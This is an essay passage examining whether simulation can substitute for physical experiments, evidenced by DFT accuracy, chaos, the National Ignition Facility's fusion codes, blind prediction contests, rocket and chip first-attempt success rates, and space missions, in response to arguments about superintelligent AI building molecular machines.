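The graders compared every answer with a specialist's calculation, not with a measurement. This is a fair way to test what follows from a theory. For a new molecular bearing, though, nobody has a correct answer to compare with, and the equations are usually too hard to solve without approximations. An AI might calculate without a mistake and still get the wrong answer because one of the approximations was poor.

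## How far simulation can stand in for testing

If an AI could simulate a molecular bearing exactly, it wouldn't need to build one to test it. But exact calculations take far more computing than anyone has, some systems magnify tiny errors until a forecast is worthless, and the people who write a simulation leave things out, sometimes without realising those things matter.

### What accuracy costs

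The computational physicist who came up with the silicon block and the cat's name also gives an example from their field. LEDs, solar cells and transistors depend on a material's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons can't have. In an LED, the width of the gap sets the colour of the light. Suppose an AI is given the chemical make-up and crystal structure of a material it has never seen and has to calculate the band gap to within 1 percent.

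To simulate matter instead of testing it, an AI in principle only has to solve the Schrödinger equation, which physicists have known since 1926. The solution is a wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. Because electrons repel each other, the AI can't treat them one at a time. If it divides space into a coarse grid with 10 points in each direction, one electron has 1,000 possible positions, and two electrons have a million possible arrangements. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons and therefore 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, arrangements. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰, so no computer could even store the wavefunction.

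Chemists don't need to store every arrangement of a molecule's electrons, because they have methods that keep only the important ones. For small molecules, the best of these methods are about as accurate as a good measurement. But the computing time for the standard method grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as big takes 128 times as long.

For anything larger, most researchers use density-functional theory (DFT). It replaces the wavefunction with the electron density, which is the amount of electron charge at each point. On the same coarse grid, describing salt takes 1,000 numbers with the density instead of 10⁸⁴ with the wavefunction. DFT needs a term called the exchange-correlation functional, which accounts for the way electrons avoid each other. Physicists have proved that an exact version exists, but nobody knows a usable formula for it, so researchers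 have to approximate it.

The physicist compares the local density approximation (LDA) with a method called GW. LDA is a simple form of DFT that treats the electrons around each point as if they were part of a gas of uniform density, and its computing time grows as N³, where N is the number of electrons. GW describes the interactions between electrons more accurately, but its computing time grows as N⁴. If a 128-core computer takes one minute to do the LDA calculation for 100 electrons, the times are roughly as follows.

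| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | nearly 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A computer a thousand times faster could simulate ten times as many electrons in the same time with LDA, but fewer than six times as many with GW.

Neither method is reliably accurate to within 1 percent. LDA often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. In a 2006 comparison with measurements, a fast version of GW was off by over 20 percent for some materials. The full version was off by 7 percent for calcium oxide, 8 percent for diamond and 11 percent for zinc oxide. The physicist concludes that nobody can guarantee that accuracy for every material with current methods, however long the calculation runs.

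How much such errors matter depends on what the designer wants to know. Chemists usually call a calculated energy accurate if it is within 1 kilocalorie per mole of the true value. Suppose a part of the bearing has to get over an energy barrier E to move. The average time it stays stuck is proportional to e^(E/RT), and RT is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole at room temperature. An error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in the barrier changes the predicted time by a factor of about five, while an error of 5 changes it by a factor of more than 4,000. The same error would be harmless if the barrier were so low that the part would move freely either way.

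Rough calculations are often good enough for researchers because they use them to choose what to test. They might start with thousands of possible materials, discard 90 percent with a quick simulation, run a more accurate one on the rest, and make only the last few in a laboratory. This saves many experiments, but researchers still have to do the final ones.

### Better algorithms

A superintelligence might find better approximations than today's. The physicist replies that there is a mathematical limit to the accuracy anyone can reach in a given time, and asks how people can be so sure that this limit allows the accuracy an AI would need. Nobody knows whether it does, or whether today's methods are already close to the limit.

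In 2023 the physicist acknowledged that someone might improve the exchange-correlation functional. Two years later, Microsoft researchers published Skala, a functional that replaces the usual hand-written formula with a neural network. According to *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025), Skala is more accurate across a broad range of main-group chemistry than the leading hybrid functionals, which are more elaborate and slower to compute. Main-group elements include carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and silicon, but not metals such as iron and copper. *Beyond the Ground State* (2026) rates Skala's accuracy as competitive with hybrids and finds that its computing time grows as slowly with the size of the system as that of simpler methods.

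Skala's developers trained it on the results of slow, very accurate calculations rather than on laboratory measurements. They found that more varied training data made Skala more accurate without making it slower to run. An AI with plenty of computing power could do the same on a larger scale, by calculating the properties of a great many small molecules with the slow methods and using the results to predict those of larger ones. This is a good example of what Yudkowsky and Soares mean when they argue that thinking can replace some experiments.

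It doesn't remove the problem, though. *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026) describes the functional as the main "uncontrolled approximation" in practical DFT, meaning that users have no setting they can turn up to shrink the error steadily towards zero. Skala was also trained mainly on molecules in their lowest energy state, and *Beyond the Ground State* urges caution in using such functionals on anything too different from their training data. Predicting molecular energies well is also not the same as predicting band gaps well, so Skala doesn't meet the physicist's 1 percent challenge.

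The molecular machines that worry Yudkowsky would probably consist mostly of main-group elements, which Skala handles best. But they would also be large and have moving parts. A simulation of moving atoms usually advances about a millionth of a billionth of a second per step, so a part that turns a billion times a second needs a million steps for each turn. As a shortcut, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses machine learning to choose which parts of a protein simulation to model in atomic detail. The lab reports that this lets researchers follow the molecules for milliseconds instead of nanoseconds, a million times longer.

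The argument that simulation takes too much computing power was stronger in 2023 than it is now, and it will probably get weaker. It still applies to simulating a whole machine, where an AI would have to combine several approximations and wouldn't know exactly how far off each one was.

### Chaos

Chaos, the exponential growth of small errors, was one of the limits on Amodei's list. If a forecast of a chaotic system starts with an error δ₀, the error after a time t is roughly δ₀e^(λt), where λ measures how fast errors grow in that system. The forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance Δ, which happens at

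T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Each tenfold gain in the accuracy of the starting measurements adds (ln 10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to this time. Suppose λ is 1 per day and the forecaster can tolerate an error of one degree. A thermometer accurate to a tenth of a degree then gives 2.3 days of useful forecast, and one accurate to a ten-billionth of a degree, if it could be built, would give 23 days. A cleverer forecaster can't change λ, because it depends on the system.

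Weather forecasts have gained roughly one day of useful range per decade since about 1980, even though satellites and computers have improved enormously. Meteorologists think day-to-day weather can't be predicted more than about two weeks ahead. The formula overestimates how far ahead weather can be predicted, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before.

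Engineers reply that they can choose designs like Drexler's water pipe, where only the average flow matters. If two simulations of a cup of water differ only by a rounding error, the individual molecules soon end up in different places, but both simulations give the same density and viscosity. Likewise, the designer of a molecular bearing needs to know the average force on it, not the path of every molecule that hits it.

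Rare failures are harder to predict than averages. Suppose a molecular machine performs a billion operations a second, and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of jamming it. The machine will jam after about 17 minutes on average. A simulation of its first billion operations would take a huge amount of computing and would have a 99.9 percent chance of showing no jam. Chemists can make rare events happen more often in a simulation, but they generally need some idea of what kind of event to look for.

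A designer can also build a machine that corrects its own errors. Some fighter jets are unstable by design and would tumble within seconds if their computers stopped adjusting the controls. They fly safely because the computers measure and correct the error many times a second, long before it reaches the tolerance. In the formula, T becomes the longest time the machine can safely go between corrections. Robots that learn in simulation also rely on measuring and correcting their errors as they act.

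These replies seem strong when designers are free to choose how a machine works. They are weaker for a plan that depends on how a government or a crowd will react, because the planner can't replace the people with something more predictable. Some goals also require an unstable process. Laser fusion is one of them, and simulation has had an unusually long and expensive test there.

### What the fusion codes predicted

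LLNL opened the $3.5 billion National Ignition Facility (NIF) in 2009. Its 192 laser beams enter a metal cylinder about a centimetre long and heat its walls, which give off X-rays. The X-rays hit a capsule the size of a peppercorn, filled with two heavy forms of hydrogen. The capsule's outer layer blasts off and drives the rest inwards. If the fuel gets hot and dense enough, hydrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy they release heats the fuel further. The facility's goal was ignition, usually defined as a shot (one firing of the laser) that produces more fusion energy than the laser delivered.

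Physicists had good reasons to trust their simulations. The codes had more than a million lines, drew on well-tested theories and data from hundreds of nuclear tests, and took days or weeks to run on the fastest supercomputers. According to Science News' *Ignition Failed*, many of these simulations showed NIF comfortably achieving ignition. In 2005, slides from the National Ignition Campaign, the project to achieve ignition at NIF, stated that operating at 1.8 megajoules (MJ) of laser energy "will result in high yield". George Miller, then head of LLNL, said at NIF's opening that he expected ignition "relatively shortly after we turn the facility on".

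Nobody planned to rely on simulation alone. LLNL's *The Development of Indirect Drive ICF*, a presentation from before the laser was finished, projected 100 to 200 shots just to tune the system before the first attempt at ignition. An outside panel warned that serious scientific problems remained. Many simulations had predicted that Nova, a laser LLNL built in 1984, would ignite its fuel, but it never came close.

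The campaign had a self-imposed deadline of 30 September 2012. When physicists began firing at fuel capsules in 2010, some of the capsules collapsed into shapeless blobs instead of staying round. On others, tiny bumps grew exponentially until the capsule looked like a knight's spiky mace, as Science News describes it. By the end of the campaign, the best yield was about 2.5 kilojoules, according to LLNL slides. That is less than 0.2% of the energy the laser put in.

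In the summer of 2012, the US Department of Energy asked a group of outside experts what had gone wrong with the National Ignition Campaign. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarises their answers. The laser, targets and measuring instruments all worked very well, but the simulation codes had wrongly predicted that the existing designs would ignite, or at least show substantial self-heating.

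Physicists had to adjust the strength of the simulated X-rays by up to 60 percent to make the simulated capsules move like the real ones, and they had no physical explanation for the figure. Better data on how the capsule material behaves under pressure later cut the adjustment to about 20 percent. The yield also fell sharply once the capsule's speed passed 300 kilometres a second, short of the goal of 370, because shell material was mixing into the fuel. The reviewers worried most that the codes were now so far from reality that they were little help in choosing the next experiment.

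### One shot, simulated again

After the campaign, LLNL physicists went back to a shot from 21 March 2012, which had compressed its fuel more than any earlier shot. Each fusion reaction releases one neutron, so they compared the number of neutrons in their simulations with the number measured. *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (Osolin, 2015) gives the ratios of the two counts.

| Simulation | Simulated neutrons for each measured neutron |
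|---|---|
| One-dimensional | 125 |
| Best earlier two-dimensional | 15 |
| New three-dimensional | 1.5 |

In a one-dimensional simulation, the capsule is always perfectly round, so it can't have bumps. A two-dimensional simulation allows bumps, but only if they run all the way round the capsule, like the ridges on a turned table leg. Only a three-dimensional simulation can represent a bump on one side.

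The simulations improved mainly because they included effects that physicists had left out or underestimated, rather than because of the extra dimension. Earlier simulations of the campaign's shots had overpredicted the yield by three to ten times, even in three dimensions. The X-rays were less even than physicists had assumed, and in some shots more of the shell had mixed into the fuel. The very thin plastic membrane that held the capsule, called the tent, also disturbed the implosion much more than they had expected.

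*Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) reproduces figures from a later analysis of the same shot that separates these effects. In two-dimensional simulations, the tent alone cut the yield to a fifteenth of what a perfectly round implosion would produce, and uneven X-rays alone cut it to an eighth. With all the known flaws included, the two-dimensional simulation gave about 2.6 times the measured yield, and the three-dimensional one about 1.4 times. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from including the right flaws.

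None of this required new laws of physics. Physicists had worried about the tent before NIF opened, according to LLNL's *Cracking the Fusion Code(s)* (2025), but in 2007 their computers weren't powerful enough to simulate something so thin. By 2014 their computers could do it, so the problem was partly a lack of computing power, and a far better computer might have exposed it before the first shot.

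Agreement within a factor of 1.5 is also less impressive because the modellers already knew the measured yield and had several more years of experiments showing which effects to add. Modellers could only test whether the codes now had predictive power by using them on a shot that hadn't happened yet.

### Ignition

Over the next ten years, the yield rose more than a thousandfold. The slides from LLNL list the main steps.

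| Stage | Fusion energy | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 campaign | 2.5 kJ | |
| "High-foot" shots | 25 kJ | more stable implosions |
| Diamond capsules | 55 kJ | new shell material, thinner filling tube, rounder implosions |
| Improved diamond designs | 170 kJ | more energy reaching the fuel, better-made capsules |
| August 2021 | 1,350 kJ | |
| December 2022 | 3,150 kJ | thicker shell, more laser energy |

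Physicists originally expected about 1 MJ of laser energy to be enough for fusion ignition. In July 2022, *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) put current estimates at about 5 to 10 MJ, depending on the model. Five months later, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) achieved ignition with 2.05 MJ.

The design that succeeded differed only slightly from the one before. Kritcher, Zylstra and colleagues (2024), in *Design of the first fusion experiment to achieve target energy gain*, explain that repeats of the August 2021 shot produced only 30 to 50 percent of its yield, partly because the new capsules had more defects. The team therefore wanted a design that would tolerate flaws. Their simulations suggested making the diamond shell about 8 percent thicker and using about 7 percent more laser energy.

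The designers first tried this in September 2022. The fuel came out flattened instead of round, and the shot produced 1.22 MJ. They then adjusted their simulation until it matched that shot, and it predicted that fixing the shape would more than double the yield and raise it above the laser energy. They changed the balance between the beams, and on 5 December the laser delivered 2.05 MJ and the fuel released 3.15 MJ.

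This was a real prediction, and a good one, but the design had already had one full test, for which the simulation had predicted the wrong fuel shape. The physicists were also still multiplying the laser power in their simulations by artificial factors to match measurements from earlier shots. In 2009 the same kind of code had failed to predict how a new system would behave, but by 2022 the codes could predict the effect of a modest change to a system that physicists had been measuring for over a decade.

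### Was the forecast 50 percent or 74 percent?

LLNL also calculated the odds of success before the December shot. The method shows how simulations and measurements can work together.

The forecasters started with about 30,000 simulations of the 2021 design, each with different flaws, such as uneven X-rays or shell material in the fuel. They trained a neural network to imitate these simulations, because the next step needed about a million runs and the simulation code was far too slow. They then used the network to work out which flaws would explain the measurements from the August 2021 shot and its repeats, and from that, how much the flaws varied between shots. They ran a few dozen simulations of the new design, adapted the network to it, and calculated how it would perform with the same range of flaws.

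LLNL reports that the team finished its forecast in late November 2022 and showed the results to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. The predicted chance of ignition was 50.2 percent, compared with 17.3 percent for the 2021 design. At a press conference the week after the shot, the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, described the forecast as a "better than 50% chance", according to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*.

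*Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), the formal paper published in August 2025, gives a higher number. Its abstract says the team had put the probability of ignition above 70 percent before the experiment. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gives the figure as 74 percent.

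The likely explanation comes from Kelli Humbird, one of the forecasters, who told Gizmodo that later changes to the model's physics had raised the figure from 50 to 70 percent. So LLNL's leaders saw a forecast of about 50 percent before the shot, and the 74 percent most likely comes from an improved version of the model that uses only data from before the shot. The abstract does not distinguish between the two forecasts. Kustowski and colleagues' slides from 2023 give another pair of figures, 48 percent for the new design and 7 percent for the old one, which suggests that the exact numbers depended a good deal on the version of the model.

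The shot's result can't show which version was better, because a success is only about 1.5 times as likely if the true chance is 74 percent as it is if the chance is 50 percent. The forecasters also predicted a yield of two to three times the 2021 record, and the actual yield was 2.3 times that record. Humbird said at the time that one good prediction doesn't validate a model. Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots with the same laser energy also agreed with the predictions, which is better evidence.

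After 12 years of shots, and with some of the world's largest computers, the best forecast for a slightly modified design was a chance of success between about 50% and 75%. Even the higher figure would be alarming for someone planning a single attempt.

### Shots and computing

It is hard to say how much of NIF's progress came from experiments and how much from computing, because each depended on the other. Physicists saw in their data that something was wrong with the capsules, and three-dimensional simulations showed that the tent holding the capsules was leaving scars on them. The physicists changed how the tent held the capsule, and the next shots improved as the simulations had predicted.

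The shots probably contributed more. They revealed most of the missing effects and supplied the correction factors that the codes still needed in 2022. The forecast of that year's success also relied on repeat shots to learn how much the flaws varied. Simulations were sometimes misleading, too. Kritcher and colleagues mention earlier attempts to squeeze the fuel harder. Detailed simulations predicted that this would raise the yield, but it didn't, probably because the implosions became less stable.

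But simulations spared NIF many shots. NIF can make only a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year, Humbird told Gizmodo, and there are far too many combinations of laser pulse, shell and fuel to try them all. In *How numerical simulations helped to achieve breakeven in inertial confinement fusion implosions*, Marinak credits simulations with showing that several flaws together were holding back the yield, so fixing one at a time wouldn't be enough. Without simulations, the physicists might have needed several more decades.

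An AI with the simulation codes of 2009 could have avoided one of the mistakes by looking at Nova's record, concluding that the codes were too optimistic, and giving ignition a low probability. It would have forecast better than NIF's managers, but it still wouldn't have known how to make the capsule ignite. If it had been free to choose another goal, it might have picked one that didn't require compressing anything to a fortieth of its width.

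Laser fusion is an extreme case, and a molecular bearing might be much easier to predict. The tent is the worrying part of the comparison, because a part that exists only to hold something else in place is easy to leave out of a simulation.

### Predicting without seeing the answer

Some fields test their simulations in blind contests, in which the organisers keep their measurements secret until everyone has submitted a prediction.

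In 2000 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) put a two-bladed wind turbine, 10 metres across, in a NASA wind tunnel. Unlike in a field, the engineers could keep the wind steady and knew its speed precisely. NREL gave more than a dozen groups of specialists the shape of the blades and data on the lift and drag of the blade's cross-section, and asked them to predict the turbine's power and the forces on its blades at various wind speeds.

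The easiest case was a gentle, steady wind blowing straight at the turbine. Even there, predictions of power ranged from 25 to 175 percent of the measured value, and predictions of the force bending the blades ranged from 85 to 150 percent. In stronger winds, when air no longer flows smoothly over the blades (which engineers call stall), predictions of power ranged from 30 to 275 percent.

Most groups had divided the blade into slices and looked up the lift and drag of each slice in tables. The tables were accurate, but they came from tests on wing sections that weren't rotating, and rotation changes how a blade stalls. An AI could make the same mistake if it put proven components into a new machine and relied on their published measurements.

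One group, at Denmark's Risø laboratory, came close to the measurements at most wind speeds. It used a supercomputer to solve the equations of airflow around the blades directly instead of relying on the tables. This supports the idea that more computing and fewer shortcuts can replace some testing. But before NREL released its data, the Risø prediction was one of many that disagreed with each other. An AI might have identified it as the best by examining the methods, since it contained fewer assumptions. The specialists who had used the other methods evidently hadn't expected to be so far off.

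In 2012, Sandia National Laboratories, another US government laboratory, ran a similar contest on predicting cracks in metal. It chose an ordinary stainless steel, cut it into a new but simple shape with a notch and a few holes, and pulled it apart. Thirteen teams received measurements of the steel and predicted when the crack would start and which way it would go. Their methods ranged from short engineering calculations to elaborate simulations at several scales. Their answers varied widely, even though people have studied how steel breaks for well over a century.

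AlphaFold 2 was also tested in a blind contest, but its predictions were excellent. The difference may be due to the data. AlphaFold was trained on measured proteins and then tested on more proteins. The wind turbine specialists had plenty of measurements of wing sections, but far fewer of spinning blades in stall.

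## How often first attempts have succeeded in hard engineering

When a simulation leaves something out, engineers often find out when they first use the real machine. Rockets provide the best record of how often this happens. Engineers can fire the engines on a test stand, bend the structure and run the guidance software in a simulated flight. But they can't reproduce a whole launch on the ground, so a rocket's first launch is also its first full test.

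### New rockets

Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013), an article from a company that keeps a database of space launches, counts 22 brand-new rockets since 1990, 11 of which failed on their first flight. Only 3 of the 10 that first flew in 2000 or later had failed, so Seradata suggested that new rockets were becoming more reliable.

Ten flights are too few to show that. Even if half of all new rockets failed, about one in six samples of ten would contain three or fewer failures. The improvement also didn't last. Seradata's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* (2025) lists 40 brand-new rockets since 2010, of which 18 (45 percent) failed on their first flight.

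About twelve more new designs, not counting upgraded versions of existing rockets, flew between April 2025 and November 2026, and four failed. Adding these flights to Seradata's list lowers the failure rate slightly, to 42 percent. Only eight of all 276 attempts to reach orbit in the first eleven months of 2026 failed, because most of those launches used rockets with a long record.

The figures depend on what counts as a failure. Seradata counts the first flights of both Europe's Ariane 6, in 2024, and Rocket Lab's Electron, in 2017, as failures. Ariane 6 put several small satellites into orbit but couldn't restart its upper stage to bring it back down. Electron was flying normally, but safety officers ended the flight after losing its data because a contractor had misconfigured ground equipment. For a plan with only one attempt, the Ariane 6 flight might have been good enough, but the Electron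 flight would have been a failure despite the rocket's sound design.

Companies define success in their own ways. The German company Isar Aerospace launched its Spectrum rocket in March 2025, and it fell into the sea after about 30 seconds of powered flight. Seradata reports that the chief executive called this "a great success". The next Spectrum reached orbit, though only 17 months later, so the first flight was at least a useful experiment.

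### Experience and proven parts

Companies that have built rockets before do much better than newcomers on a new rocket's first flight. The Space Review's *First flight facts* (2006) covers 29 new rockets that first flew between 1980 and early 2002. Newcomers failed 73 percent of the time and experienced companies 33 percent. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial launches, gives similar figures for the same period in its *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005). Newcomers failed in eight of 11 launches and experienced developers in five of 18. The figures probably differ slightly because The Space Review counts a satellite left in the wrong orbit as a failure.

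SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times before it reached orbit in 2008. Two years later, the company's much larger Falcon 9 succeeded on its first flight.

The failure rate is lower still for modified rockets. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, counted 15 failures in 151 launches by experienced makers. They count a rocket as new after any significant change, such as a new engine or a different set of boosters, so their list has nine versions of the Atlas 5. Their 151 launches include both first and second flights.

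| Rockets counted | Flights | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers' rockets, 1980–2002 (FAA) | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Brand-new rockets, 1990–2013 (Seradata) | 22 | 11 | 50% |
| Brand-new rockets, 2010–2025 (Seradata) | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| Experienced developers' new rockets, 1980–2002 (FAA) | 18 | 5 | 28% |
| Experienced makers' new or modified rockets, first two flights, 1980–2017 (Cross and Vesely) | 151 | 15 | 10% |

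A modified rocket consists mostly of proven components, and the people launching it have already made many of the possible mistakes on earlier flights. Cross and Vesely point out that the usual risk calculations describe a mature rocket, after flights have exposed its design errors and faulty procedures. The real risk on a first flight can be about ten times the calculated risk.

A component is proven only for the conditions in which people have used it. In June 1996 Europe launched the first Ariane 5 with a guidance unit from Ariane 4, where it had a good record. The new rocket picked up sideways speed much faster than Ariane 4 had, so one number grew too large for the space the software had set aside for it, and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight.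 Investigators concluded that engineers could have found the problem on the ground by running the unit with Ariane 5's planned trajectory.

Testing whole stages on the ground also seems to matter. Day (2006), in *Our rockets always blow up*, counted 25 successes, two partial successes and 21 failures among the first orbital attempts of different rocket families from Sputnik onward. The list includes both giant Moon rockets of the 1960s, the Saturn V as a success and the Soviet N-1 as a failure. NASA fired each Saturn V stage on a test stand before first flying all three together in 1967, and that flight had no serious problems. The N-1's first stage had 30 engines, and its builders had no stand on which to fire them together. That stage failed on all four of the rocket's flights.

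A successful first flight doesn't prove a design. The second Saturn V shook violently and lost two engines on the way up. United Launch Alliance (ULA) first flew its Vulcan rocket successfully in January 2024, but lost the fifth Vulcan in November 2026 with 40 satellites on board. According to CBS News' *United Launch Alliance loses Vulcan rocket and 40 Amazon Leo internet satellites*, this was ULA's first outright failure since the company began in 2006. The lost rocket was the first Vulcan to fly with six boosters, although the boosters seem to have worked.

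### Computer chips

Most new computer chips need at least one respin, in which the company corrects the design and manufactures the chip again. This happens even though chips seem easier to get right the first time, since their transistors are proven components and engineers can simulate their logic in great detail before anyone makes them.

Siemens, which sells chip-design software, has worked with Wilson Research Group since 2007 to survey engineers about how often projects succeed with their first silicon, meaning the first chips back from the factory. Siemens reported that the rate had historically been about 30 percent and had dropped to 24 percent by 2022. It was 14 percent in 2024, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, and 5 percent according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

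Part of this fall may come from a change in who answered the survey. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* reports that participants were recruited from industry lists until 2022 and have come from a company that supplies survey participants since 2024. Only the drop from 24 to 14 percent spans that change, so the later drop from 14 to 5 percent is harder to dismiss. The 5 percent is about 16 of the 320 participants in Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) who worked on chips of this kind, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large fall. Many of the participants design processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right.

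A first chip that needed a respin may also have done nearly everything correctly, with one fault that customers would notice. Some respins happen because the company changes its mind about what the chip should do. Semiconductor Engineering quotes an executive at Synopsys, another design-software company, who says that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. An AI with one attempt might be able to use a slightly faulty chip, but the survey results don't show how many first chips were good enough for that.

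Better reasoning should help a lot with chips, because many faults are logic errors that a computer could catch before manufacture. Siemens found in 2016 that projects with more mature checking methods were more likely to succeed first time. Inexperience makes first-time success less likely, as it does with rockets. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline in first-time success by 2024 was especially marked among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own.

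An AI that can produce long computer-checked proofs might avoid most of the logical mistakes, but a proof covers only the requirements that somebody has stated. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how every block of a chip can pass its own checks and the product can still fail, because the hardware, software and power supply affect each other in ways nobody wrote down.

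### Curiosity and Webb

NASA has twice in recent years risked billions of dollars on a sequence of steps it could not rehearse. In August 2012 the Curiosity rover reached Mars at about 21,000 kilometres an hour and had seven minutes to stop. A heat shield and a parachute did most of the braking. A platform with eight rocket engines then slowed almost to a hover and lowered the one-tonne rover to the ground on cables. Radio signals took about 14 minutes to reach Earth, so nobody could have intervened.

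The landing sequence worked the first time. Nobody had flown all of it on Earth, where the gravity is much stronger and the air about a hundred times denser. Instead, engineers simulated the landing thousands of times and tested the parts. They opened the parachute in the world's largest wind tunnel and flew the landing radar on a helicopter and a fighter jet. They also put samples of the heat shield in a stream of very hot gas. In 2007 the planned material failed in one of these tests, and they replaced it with one that had already protected a NASA capsule returning from a comet.

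The parachute and heat shield also built on designs from the Viking landings of 1976. During the descent, Curiosity measured its height and speed and steered accordingly, so it had feedback even without help from Earth. The mission cost about $2.5 billion and launched two years late.

The James Webb Space Telescope was too big for its rocket, so it had to launch folded up and open in space over two weeks. Its destination was 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, far beyond the reach of any repair crew. NASA counted 344 places where a single failure could have ruined or badly damaged the mission. All 178 devices that held parts of the telescope folded had to release, and all of them released successfully in late December 2021 and early January 2022.

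Engineers had unfolded the sunshield and mirrors on the ground, with supports to offset gravity. They had also cooled the mirrors and instruments in a vacuum chamber for about three months. No chamber was large enough to open the tennis-court-sized sunshield in cold and vacuum, so it first opened under those conditions in space. Controllers on Earth had time to react to problems. They sent the main commands one at a time, and at one point they paused to investigate motors that were warmer than they wanted.

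In 1998 NASA planned to launch Webb in 2007 for about $1 billion, but the work took far longer and cost around $10 billion. Tests found many faults that could have ended the mission. In 2018, for example, screws and washers came off the sunshield's cover when engineers blasted the spacecraft with sound to imitate a launch.

Similar missions have failed despite a lot of testing. The antenna of the Jupiter probe Galileo opened properly on the ground but jammed in space in 1991, probably because long truck journeys had worn away its lubricant. The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in 1990 with a mirror of the wrong shape. The mirror's makers had assembled their most precise testing device incorrectly, then ground the mirror to match it. Two cruder instruments had shown the error, but the makers trusted the precise one. Astronauts were able to reach Hubble and correct its optics three years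 later.

Success in landing on Mars has varied widely between space programs. Before Curiosity, six of NASA's seven full-size landers had succeeded. No Soviet or European lander has worked for more than a couple of minutes on the surface. China's first attempt to land on Mars succeeded in 2021, after it had landed on the Moon three times.

### When experiments are expensive

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use space probes as evidence that people need fewer experiments when experiments are expensive. Programmers release software that doesn't quite work and fix whatever breaks, because trying again costs almost nothing, while the builders of a space probe spend years getting it right before launch.

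Rocket companies do respond to cost in this way. The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, draft guidance for launch licence applicants, says that "fail fast" developers have more failures on early flights than those who try to remove weaknesses beforehand. SpaceX wanted to learn quickly from its Starship rocket, which began launching in 2023 and first reached Earth orbit on its 14th flight, in September 2026. NASA's Space Launch System reached orbit on its first attempt in 2022, but that took 11 years and more than $20 billion, even though NASA reused engines and booster parts from the Space Shuttle. A failure rate of 45 percent therefore partly reflects how much failure companies are willing to accept. If they had only had one attempt, some would have tested more and done better.

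The engineers behind Curiosity and Webb did without a full rehearsal and made up for it with an enormous number of tests on the parts. The two missions show that a very complicated machine can work on the first attempt, but they aren't evidence that thinking can replace experiments.

High stakes don't guarantee careful work either. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, and investigators judged that the project had been underfunded by about 30 percent. The most likely cause of the loss was a false touchdown signal, produced as the landing legs unfolded, which led the software to turn off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers had run a test that could have revealed the problem, but the sensors had faulty wiring at the time. They fixed the wiring but didn't repeat that part of the test.

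Private Moon landers have had the same trouble on much smaller budgets. Companies and non-profit groups made seven attempts between 2019 and 2025, and only Firefly Aerospace's Blue Ghost landed upright and worked as planned, in March 2025. Its builders also had one chance, and NASA paid only about $100 million for the mission, so success is possible on a low budget.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that engineers give probes general-purpose equipment so that they can try new ideas without launching another spacecraft. For example, part of the Curiosity rover's drill mechanism stopped working properly in late 2016, and engineers found a way to drill by pushing with the rover's arm instead. But this took them until May 2018, and they needed experiments on a copy of the rover in California to learn how to do it.

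### Nuclear weapons

The first nuclear weapons are the best-known case of people trusting a calculation when the stakes were very high. In 1945 the Manhattan Project had two designs. Its scientists tested the more complicated one, which used plutonium, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July. They never tested a complete uranium bomb before an American crew dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August, and it worked as they expected.

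They had tested its parts separately and considered the design simple enough to trust. They also had too little enriched uranium to use any on a test. The lack of experiments did push them to rely on theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict, but only for the design they already trusted most.

The plutonium design also worked on its first try, though the scientists had been much less sure about it. Some of the best physicists in the world had worked on the same calculations for more than a year, but their guesses in a betting pool on the size of the explosion ranged from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT. The result was roughly 20,000 tons.

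The scientists had earlier planned to use the simpler design for plutonium too, based on measurements of tiny samples. In 1944, laboratory measurements showed that plutonium from a new reactor behaved differently from those samples, and the scientists had to abandon the plan. The difference came from how the plutonium was made, like the phosphorus in a block of silicon.

Nine years later, on 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had calculated a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15. They had assumed that one ingredient of the fuel would contribute almost nothing, and nobody had checked that assumption under the right conditions. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September. Five weeks after Castle Bravo, a test of a different laboratory's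 design was expected to yield about a megaton but produced roughly a ninth of that.

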